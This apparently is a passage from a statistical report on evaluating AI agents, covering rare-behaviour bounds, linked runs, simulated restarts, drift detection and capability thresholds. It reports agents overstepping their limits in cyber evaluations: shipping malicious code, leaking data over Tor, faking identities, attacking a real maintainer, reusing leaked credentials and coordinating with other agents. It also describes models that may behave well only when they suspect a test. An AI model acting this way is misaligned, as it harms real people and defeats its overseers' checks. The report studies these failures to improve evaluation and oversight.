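AISI learned of the incident from its security team, not from its evaluation results. On the morning of 28 July the team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the evaluation then reviewed the agent's activity and found the malicious code change. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun as early as 25 July.

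An agent that spends hours deceiving a stranger but never reaches the flag gets the same score as one that tries a few passwords and gives up. This seems to have happened with Mythos 5. A reader who summarised AISI's technical report under Schneier's article wrote that the model captured no flag in any of the affected runs. If so, all nine were scored as ordinary failures, and repeating the evaluation a hundred times would have produced a precise success rate without revealing the deception.

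To catch such behaviour, an evaluator has to check for it separately. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of ordinary coding work with hidden risks, uses two sets of programs. One determines whether the agent finished the task, and the other examines files, databases and server logs for evidence of a specified harm. If an agent installs a malicious package that steals a password, its transcript may look normal, but the receiving server's log records the password's arrival.

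This method works for harms that the evaluator anticipated. AISI had not expected its agents to target real people, so it would probably not have written a check for that. It has since introduced monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run, and it is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed. Until such an audit is finished, earlier evaluations with open internet access that seemed clean can't support a zero-event bound, because nobody checked them for this behaviour.

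The length of the run also mattered. The most serious case lasted 34.5 hours, according to the timeline Willison reproduces from the technical report. The agent first searched the internet for software related to the task and mistook an unrelated project for part of the exercise. It then tried several times to get the code accepted, and later tried to discredit the person who had publicly warned about it. An evaluation that stopped after a few hours would have missed most, perhaps all, of this sequence.

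### Runs that affect one another

The formulas above assume that runs are independent, but in July they were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

OpenAI (2026) reports that Sol, in one of its two unsanctioned actions, used an access credential that another developer's agent had left in public view. Sol's rate of 1 in 35 therefore comes from an environment that earlier agents had already changed. Sol might have acted differently if AISI had tested it alone. Its other action, which made a server in the test environment reachable from the internet, did not obviously depend on the credential.

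Dependence between runs can cause an evaluator to miss a behaviour or to overestimate how common it is. In an invented example, an agent working alone misbehaves in 2% of runs, but once one agent has misbehaved and left an account of it, each later agent misbehaves with a probability of 50%. Over a series of ten runs, the average rate is 6% per run. Ten independent runs at that rate would reveal the behaviour 47% of the time, but the linked series would reveal it only 18% of the time, because each run has only a 2% chance of producing the first case. Most evaluators using the linked series would see no misbehaviour, and a few would see several cases and overestimate how often an isolated agent misbehaves.

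The confidence intervals for the July incident have the same weakness. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol, which would normally count as significant. But if some of the nine Mythos 5 runs happened only because of an earlier one, there were fewer than nine independent cases, and the evidence for a difference is weaker than the p-value implies.

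A larger case occurred the same month in OpenAI's internal cyber evaluation, the one that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, according to an investigation by METR (2026) and Redwood Research. If 1,200 independent runs had all been clean, the upper bound would have been 0.25%. But runs that share a message board may behave more like one large run, and calculating how many independent runs they are equivalent to requires data on how the agents influenced each other.

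An evaluator can keep runs from affecting one another by giving each its own copy of the environment, blocking the routes by which agents could leave things for one another, and deleting what each run leaves behind. This is hard to do completely when the test uses the real internet. The evaluator can at least record the order of the runs and report how many cases occurred before any agent found another's traces.

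### Simulations that begin after the failures

AISI could not safely repeat the July test on the open internet, so it built a simulated version. Another AI model simulates the environment by generating a realistic reply to every command, so nothing reaches a real system. AISI wrote 100 scenarios, each with a cybersecurity challenge and a clearly stated target. The agent starts with a summary of earlier, failed attempts, like the summaries that compaction produces in a long run. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (September 2026) explains that starting from a summary let AISI study long operations without running them in full. AISI ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns.

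Starting runs from a summary is an efficient way to study late behaviour. The probability that a behaviour occurs in a full run is the probability of reaching the critical situation multiplied by the probability of the behaviour once there. If only 5% of full runs reach that situation, the other 95% provide no information about how the model behaves in it. When every run starts at the critical point, they all provide that information. The resulting rate is conditional on reaching that point, so evaluators still have to measure how often full runs do.

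AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that the victim will install. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of simulations, according to Constantin (2026), *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. A later AISI study by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found a rate of 32% for GPT-6 Astra in 300 runs. The difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance.

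The later study covers eight models. The right-hand column below uses the formula and the study's rates to show how often ten runs, each on a randomly chosen scenario, would all miss the behaviour.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Chance that ten runs show none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | about 0.01% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | 43% |
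| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | 90% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | not known |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | not known |

The behaviour appeared in one of 300 runs for Mythos 5.1 and in none for Opus 5.5, so the data don't show that the models' rates differ. The upper bound for Opus 5.5 is 1.0% if all 300 runs are independent, but they came from 100 scenarios run three times each. If each scenario always turned out the same way, the repeats would add no information and the bound would be 3.0%, the same as for 100 runs. The appropriate bound is somewhere between 1.0% and 3.0%.

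The mixture of scenarios also affects how an evaluator should allocate a small number of runs. Sol's 7% could mean that it attacks 7% of the time in every scenario, or that it always attacks in seven of 100 scenarios and never in the rest. In the second case, ten runs of one scenario chosen at random would miss the behaviour 93% of the time, while ten runs on different scenarios would miss it about half the time. Spreading runs over scenarios is never worse on average for finding a rare behaviour, which is one argument against putting every run into a single realistic range.

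The rates for Mythos 5 and Sol are two to three times as high as in July. The figures aren't directly comparable, because in July AISI counted any unsanctioned action and here it counts only attempts to deliver malicious code. The simulated agents also start at a point where ordinary methods have already failed, which probably raises the rates.

The measured rate also depends heavily on which behaviour the evaluator counts. Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. In 153 of its 200 runs, it reached its context-window limit before it had used all its turns. Those runs are censored, like a cyber run that exhausts its token budget, and Järviniemi and colleagues think that longer evaluations could show higher rates.

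### What a zero can hide

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. A more capable model or an easier target could remove those obstacles, and the zero-event bound doesn't cover such a change because it applies only to GPT-5.5 in these scenarios. The rates rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then to GPT-6 Astra, as expected if practical obstacles had held GPT-5.5 back.

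An agent too weak to finish a risky task can look safer on a simple count of harms than a more capable one. *V3AST-Bench* tries to separate inability from safety by pairing each risky task with a harmless twin that requires the same work. Feng and colleagues score an agent's safety only where it can complete the twin. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, passed 92.0% of the twins and still caused harm on 20.9% of the eligible risky tasks.

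Opus 5.5's zero may also be the result of the model recognising that it was being tested. The newer Anthropic models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether they would behave as intended, while Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. AISI can't tell whether the newer models have become better behaved or better at recognising the test. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could pass any number of runs.

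GPT-6 Astra's figure of 32% may instead overstate what it would do on a real network. In 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it believed that nobody could be hurt. But a model that attacks only targets it believes are simulated could still attack a real one by mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in the July incident Mythos 5 reasoned at one point that GitHub was probably real. It apparently still decided that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI therefore advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that it is in one.

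A 9 September revision of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds a similar warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Behaviour that changes as a run goes on

When a behaviour starts late, the length of each run has to enter the formula. Let F(t) be the probability that the behaviour has begun by time t. The chance of seeing it in n independent runs of length t is:

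1 − (1 − F(t))^n

Suppose that half of all runs go wrong, at a moment spread evenly between the 10th and the 40th hour. An evaluator with 100 hours of computing time could divide it in several ways:

| Runs | F(t) | Chance of seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of 5 hours | 0% | 0% |
| 4 runs of 25 hours | 25% | 68% |
| 2 runs of 50 hours | 50% | 75% |

The 20 short runs would give an upper bound of 14%. This bound is correct for five-hour runs but does not apply to longer ones, and the true rate in long runs is 50%.

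*Vending-Bench*, by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, is an early study of agents that decline over long runs. An agent manages a simulated vending machine for more than 20 million tokens per run, making simple decisions as it orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Agents forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and some then turned to irrelevant activity and rarely recovered. The collapses did not coincide with the model's memory filling up, so a larger memory would not necessarily have prevented them.

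*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal they are given at the start when they are later exposed to competing objectives. The best agent, also built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some degree. The drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text. Both studies used models now far behind the frontier, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. Their designs are still useful because they follow one agent long enough to see it change.

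Järviniemi and colleagues provide evidence of change within a run. They cut off the record of the most serious July run just before the agent submitted its malicious code, then restarted models from a summary of the work so far, with simulated replies. They added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In 25 restarts with all 16 clarifications, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer's status after every turn. As the runs continued, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this.

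Mythos 5's actions did not change at all. With 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 restarts, which implies an attack rate of at least 89% by the zero-event formula applied in reverse. When the researchers also added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 restarts. That result fits any rate from about 3% to 31%, so the instruction helped a great deal, but it is unclear whether the remaining risk is small.

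AISI interprets this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with the task. The evidence for this is fairly good, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, and every invalid reason the researchers found pointed towards the maintainer being simulated. For instance, it treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. The explanation that training rewards such reasoning is more speculative, and AISI says it lacks the information about training to test it.

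Asking a model what it would do takes less time than a long run, but the same experiment shows that it is not a reliable substitute. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Five other models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would cause real harm. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the wording of the question, and for some models it nearly disappeared when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An evaluator who relied on questions would have correctly concluded that these models understood the limits of the exercise, but that understanding did not predict how they would behave.

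### Forecasting rare behaviour at deployment scale

A company may answer more requests in a day than an evaluator could test in a year. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 runs, a test of 300 runs has a 3% chance of showing it, while a million runs in deployment would produce about a hundred cases. The zero-event bound can't make up for this difference in scale, because it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the number of test runs.

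In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go beyond counting failures by estimating an elicitation probability for each request in a test set, which is the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are far too small for a failure to be likely in testing. However, a developer can calculate the probability of a specific harmful answer by multiplying the model's token probabilities, and can get a value such as one in a billion without ever seeing the model produce that answer.

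The forecast depends on how the largest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a straight line:

log(share of requests with a score above x) ≈ b − ax

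The method fits a line with coefficients a and b to the highest scores in the test set, then extends it to the share 1/n to get the expected score for the worst of n requests. Each tenfold increase in the number of requests therefore multiplies −log p for the worst request by the same factor.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10^−9 and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and the method assumes that it will keep doing so:

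| Number of requests | Probability for the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−9 |
| 1,000 | 10^−6 |
| 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 100,000 | about 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.7% |

A test of 1,000 requests would almost certainly show no failures. But a million requests are forecast to include at least one with a real chance of producing the behaviour, and a user who found that request could repeat it.

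Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of requests. The forecasts could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times the number of requests tested. The conditions were favourable, however, because the larger sets came from the same source as the small ones.

The method works only if the straight line continues beyond the data and the test requests resemble those in deployment. When attackers search for requests that work, deployment requests no longer resemble the test set. The line may also fail to continue if a new kind of request appears. For example, if one request in 100,000 comes from a group missing from the test set, the highest test scores contain no information about that group.

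The method is also hard to apply to long agent runs, because it requires a probability for each scenario and there is no single text whose probability an evaluator could calculate. The July attack could have unfolded in countless ways, over many hours and with replies from real websites in between. Evaluators can try to estimate the probability from repeated runs instead, but five runs of a scenario can't distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in ten. Restarting runs from a critical point, as AISI did, can make some of these probabilities large enough to measure. To use them to forecast behaviour in deployment, a developer would also have to know how often ordinary work leads an agent to such a point.

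## Telling a real change from noise after deployment

Developers usually test a model around its release, but people use it for months or years afterward. If an evaluator repeats the test later and gets a different score, the cause may be chance, a change in the model, or a change in the setup around it. Almost all the evidence on such changes comes from ordinary questions and coding work, so applying it to dangerous-capability evaluations is partly inference.

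### What can change

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark score as the joint product of the model, test version, prompts and scaffold, budget, grader and date. Several of these can change while the model's name stays the same.

| What changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Can change what the model is able to do, or only how it tends to respond |
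| The serving software | Leaves the weights alone, but can make the answers worse or better |
| The scaffold and tools | Change what people can do with the same model |
| The token budget | Changes what people can do with the same model |
| Users' skill at elicitation | Changes what people can do with the same model |
| The tasks or the grader | Change only the measurement |

The capability that matters for a safety decision is what someone could achieve with the model and everything else available to them. A better public scaffold raises that capability even if the weights stay the same. But if an evaluator cuts a test's token budget to save money, the score may fall even though that capability hasn't changed.

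### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the best-known report of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) told the March and June versions of GPT-4 to think step by step and asked them whether various numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while the older GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

An early reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. In the reply's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime and the June version called nearly all of them composite. On a test with only primes, a change in the model's usual guess looks like a lost skill. The study's coding test had a similar flaw. The June version added text around its programs that kept them from running as written, and the study counted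 those answers as failures without checking whether the code itself was correct.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added 500 composites and measured the drop from 84.0% to 51.1% on this balanced set. A model that called every number prime would score 50% on it, so the March version evidently had some skill. The two tests probably gave different results because the reply left out the easy composites, those with a factor below 30. The June version had mostly stopped working through the problem. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, and the instruction to think step by step, which had added 24 points in March, added almost nothing.

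The reply's main argument still holds. Models acquire their capabilities in a long, expensive first stage of training, and cheaper fine-tuning can then bring them out or suppress them. A lower score after an update may therefore mean only that the old prompt no longer works. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions between March and June. If a dangerous-capability score falls because the model refuses more often or skips its reasoning, an attacker with a better prompt may recover the lost performance. An evaluator should try new prompts before concluding that the danger has fallen.

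OpenAI offered both versions openly under separate dates, so the study does not show a model changing silently under a fixed name.

### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic's Claude models got worse without an announced change in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models, which use three kinds of chip. The company says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. At the worst point, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

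According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation. Anthropic's own evaluations missed it. In a passage Willison quotes, the company explains that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and that the company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had seen the problem.

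Such a fault is also hard to detect because it may lower the average score only slightly. If a fault reaches 16% of requests and cuts their success rate from 60% to 40%, the score on a test with one request per task falls by only 3.2 points. If the standard deviation of a benchmark run is 1.5 points, comparing one run before the fault with one during it would miss the drop about two times in three. Anthropic's remedies included running evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

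A second episode, in spring 2026, had nothing to do with the weights or the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding product to three changes in the software around the model:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, which made the model think less before answering. It reversed this on April 7.
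- On March 26, it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed this on April 20.

People who used the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) were unaffected. An evaluator testing through the API would have correctly found that the models had not changed, but would have missed the change in the product. An evaluator testing the product could also have missed the idle-session bug if no run paused for an hour.

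Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the reported problems at first. The company had tested the word limits for several weeks without seeing a decline. It later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### Testing whether the model is still the same

An evaluator can check whether a service has changed without measuring any capability. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted reference, which can be a copy of the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both contain the same token. They then calculate:

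distance = (average matches within the first collection) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

If the service has not changed, answers from different collections should resemble each other as much as answers from the same collection, and the distance between the collections should be near zero. Suppose answers match at 12 positions on average within each collection but only 9 between them. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To test whether chance could explain a distance this large, the evaluator shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the distance, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the evaluator concludes that the service has changed.

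This test had a median power of 77.4% against altered versions of open-weight models, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included storing the weights with fewer digits, which saves money, and adding a hidden statistical watermark to the text. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's offering of one model) for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published.

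Running this test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at the prices of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced the cost to 14 cents. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and record the model's probabilities for the most likely candidates for that token. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method compares their averages over many requests, again by shuffling. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning. Its main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, reveal these probabilities.

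One study monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two providers replied that they could not share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly. The study detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4 per endpoint per year. The alarm threshold was deliberately high, so the study may have missed smaller changes.

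The 2026 method by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues needs only the output text. It uses the near-ties between tokens that make a model give different answers at temperature 0. The evaluator sends many short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie on these prompts, and the model then gives the same answer every time. The evaluator samples each kept prompt 50 times at the start and three times at each later check.

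In 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules. A provider's public log confirmed one change. On January 29, the provider had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

These tests detect changes well but do little to identify the cause. New chips or a different numerical program can trigger an alarm without affecting any capability that matters, and a test that looks only at the first token can miss a fault that appears late in a long session. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and answer them from the original model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao's test to unofficial resellers of model access and warns against treating a pass as proof of faithful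 service, since the test covers only the sampled prompts.

### Daily scores and users' complaints

In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) measure performance directly. They put about a hundred private questions, such as naming a bird from a photograph, to 16 hosted models, most of them once a day. In the second half of August 2026, no model showed a steady trend, but scores varied enough to change the ranking. The researchers suggest that models may both improve and degrade after release.

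Chance could explain those movements. If a third of the questions have mixed results, as for GPT-5 on METR's two-hour tasks, the score from one pass through a hundred questions has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. With that much noise, GPT-5.5, which averaged 72%, would outscore GPT-5.6 Sol, which averaged 73%, on about 40% of days. The two DeepSeek models' scores fluctuated most, but these models can't read images and answered only about 35 questions each, so their scores should be noisier. Several runs on the same day would show how much of the movement is noise.

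In an earlier trial in July, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse within days. OpenAI reported changes to the model on July 29, which makes a real decline more plausible than the scores alone would.

User complaints are harder to interpret because people's standards rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They used only models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. In 2024, when most people voted, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

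Users may become stricter over time, so a rise in complaints is weak evidence that a model has declined. But in both Anthropic episodes the users were right and the evaluations were wrong, so a developer can treat complaints as a reason to retest. Human graders of laboratory protocols or written reports may also become stricter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cut the trend from an average rise of 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by estimating each month's change in strictness from other unchanged models. An evaluator can do something similar by mixing old answers in with the new ones and having the graders mark both.

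### A monitoring procedure

To separate a real change from noise, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks and keep it private, so that developers can't train on it. The model's starting score should leave room for both a rise and a fall.
2. Freeze the scaffold, prompts, token budget, memory limits and grader. If the grader is a language model, use one with published weights on the evaluator's own hardware.
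3. Make repeated baseline runs on several days and at different hours, because server load can affect the results. Calculate their average and standard deviation.
4. Retest on a schedule, after every announced change, and whenever a cheap daily equality test raises an alarm.
5. Compare each result with limits set in advance, using a control chart or another sequential test.
6. After an alarm, repeat the test and run an unchanged open-weight model through the same setup. If its score has moved too, the fault probably lies in the test.

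Suppose benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points from run to run, the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. The power formula gives 2 × 2.80² × 1.5² / 3² = 3.9, so detecting a 3-point drop with 80% power takes about four runs before the change and four after. An evaluator who has to estimate the standard deviation from those same runs needs about six before and six after.

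If the evaluator repeats this comparison every week at the 5% level, an unchanged model will cause 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 false alarms a year on average. These tend to cluster because every comparison uses the same baseline. The expected number is about 0.3 a year if the average of the four baseline runs equals the true score, but about 11 if that average is 1.5 points too high by chance. With 20 baseline runs, an error that large is very unlikely.

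A control chart uses stricter limits. In the simplest version, the evaluator raises an alarm when a result falls more than three standard deviations below the baseline average. With one benchmark run a week, the limit is 4.5 points below the baseline. An unchanged model then causes a false alarm about once in 14 years, if the baseline is accurate. But a real 3-point drop has only a 16% chance of triggering the alarm each week, so detecting it takes about six weeks on average. With four runs a week, the limit is 2.25 points, and the chance of detecting the same drop in the first week is 84%.

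A cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) finds small, lasting changes sooner, because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + baseline − score − 1.5)

The 1.5 is half the drop that the evaluator wants to detect, and it keeps ordinary noise from building up. With an alarm level of 3.8, false alarms are about as rare as on the simple chart, but a 3-point drop takes only about three weeks to detect. For a baseline of 60%, the calculation might go like this:

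| Week | Score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57.0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 56.5% | 4.0 (alarm) |

No single score in the table is low enough to trigger the simple chart. A matching sum for scores above the baseline detects improvements, which matter more than declines in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Small suites are poorly suited to this kind of monitoring. For ten tasks with GPT-5's mix of results, four benchmark runs before and four after can reliably detect only changes of about 18 points or more. Instead of adding many more runs, the evaluator can monitor a large set of short tasks and repeat the long ones when the short tasks trigger an alarm. This would miss a change that affected only long tasks, so the evaluator also needs to run those on a separate schedule.

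### Why a frozen test is not enough

Freezing the setup makes scores comparable over time, but it also hides improvements in how people use the model. AISI accepts this trade-off by using a simple scaffold and a 2.5-million-token cap to estimate its cyber time horizons. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six longest cyber tasks with the cap, and also solved the sixth every time without it.

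An evaluator therefore needs a second test of the same model with the best scaffold, prompts and budget available at the time. In an invented example, a model scores 30% at release. A year later it scores 30% again on the frozen test but 50% with current methods:

| | Setup from release | Current setup |
|---|---|---|
| At release | 30% | not yet available |
| One year later | 30% | 50% |

The frozen test suggests that the model has not changed, but the second test shows that it has become more useful to an attacker. A safety decision should rest on the 50%. With only the second test, the evaluator could not have told whether the 20-point rise came from new weights, a better scaffold or both. Developers also update weights, as they did between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the frozen test helps isolate the effect of those updates.

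Evaluators eventually have to change the test, because models come close to a perfect score or some tasks turn out to be broken. They should then run the old and new versions on the same models. Costa compared results for seven models that METR had measured on both of its suites. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6), so multiplying every old result by one constant would distort the trend. Costa estimates that detecting a distortion half as large would take about 31 models.

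### What the rules require

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most risk management standards include ongoing monitoring and review, but leaves the subject out of its survey to keep the scope manageable.

Developers' safety frameworks have used both elapsed time and changes to the model to trigger new assessments. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month rule addresses the weakness of a frozen test, since elicitation can improve while the weights stay the same. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered updates that brought unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes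 in deployment that made an earlier assessment inapplicable.

After the faults of spring 2026, Anthropic also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the instructions in its coding product. It promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. These commitments concern product quality, but the same evaluations could reveal an unexpected gain in capability.

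The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to update a model's safety report when they have reason to think that the report's case for acceptable risk no longer holds. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing power per task. For their most capable models, signatories must also send an updated report at least every six months. One exception is for models whose capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. A developer who uses that exception should state the smallest change that its tests could have detected, because a suite of ten tasks would detect only very large ones.

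## Using uncertain scores to decide whether a model crosses a threshold

Published reports describe how developers use biology, chemistry and hacking scores to decide whether a model needs extra safeguards. They do not report how often these decisions are wrong, so the error rates below are calculations.

### Ruling out a capability

Developers can't let a model help build a real weapon as a test, so they use rule-out tests. They choose a proxy task that is easier than the dangerous activity but requires one of the same skills. If the model can't do the proxy task, it presumably can't do the dangerous one. This inference fails if the dangerous activity doesn't require that skill, or if the model did badly on the proxy task because of bad luck or poor elicitation.

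*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a hypothetical example in which science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test about laboratory problems. A model's score below 60% would be strong evidence that it lacks expert skill, because answering such questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence of danger, and further tests would be needed.

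Rule-out tests stop working once models pass them. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had saturated nearly all its hacking puzzles. When this happens, a developer can either find a harder test or assume that the capability is present. Meta made that assumption for Muse Spark, which it treated as high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards were applied because it could not rule the danger out.

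Some developers instead rate a new model by comparing it with an older one. Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 5 acting against its developers' intentions to be very low, partly because the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which already had that rating. An error in the older model's rating would carry over to the new one. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated this kind of risk low rather than very low, citing incidents in cyber evaluations.

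### Why the average is the wrong number to compare

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model's success rate on a proxy task is 20% or more, and the model succeeds once in ten runs. The observed rate is 10%, but the 95% upper bound is 39%, so the true rate could be well above 20%. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would score below 20% in ten runs about 38% of the time, and a developer who looked only at the average would then not add the safeguards.

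The developer should therefore compare the upper end of the interval with the threshold. If the model never succeeds, this takes 14 runs. A model with a 20% success rate fails 14 times in a row with probability 0.8^14, or 4.4%, while 13 failures would leave 5.5%. A plan with more runs can allow a few successes:

| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a 20% rate | Chance of clearing a model with a 5% rate |
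|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 4.4% | 49% |
| 22 | 1 | 4.8% | 70% |
| 30 | 2 | 4.4% | 81% |

All three plans give about the same protection against clearing a model at the threshold. The longer ones mainly help the developer, because they are less likely to result in safeguards on a model well below the threshold. The developer has to choose the plan in advance. If it plans 14 runs, sees one success and then adds eight runs to qualify under the 22-run plan, the chance of clearing a model with a 20% success rate rises to 7%.

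### An attacker with thirty attempts

A model with a 5% success rate would pass the 14-run test about half the time. An attacker who used it for 30 independent attempts would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of succeeding at least once. A threshold of 20% per attempt is therefore far too high if the attacker can retry that often.

The developer can start from the attacker's overall chance of success instead. If the attacker can make k attempts and the developer will tolerate an overall chance q, the number of runs without a success that it needs, at 95% confidence, is:

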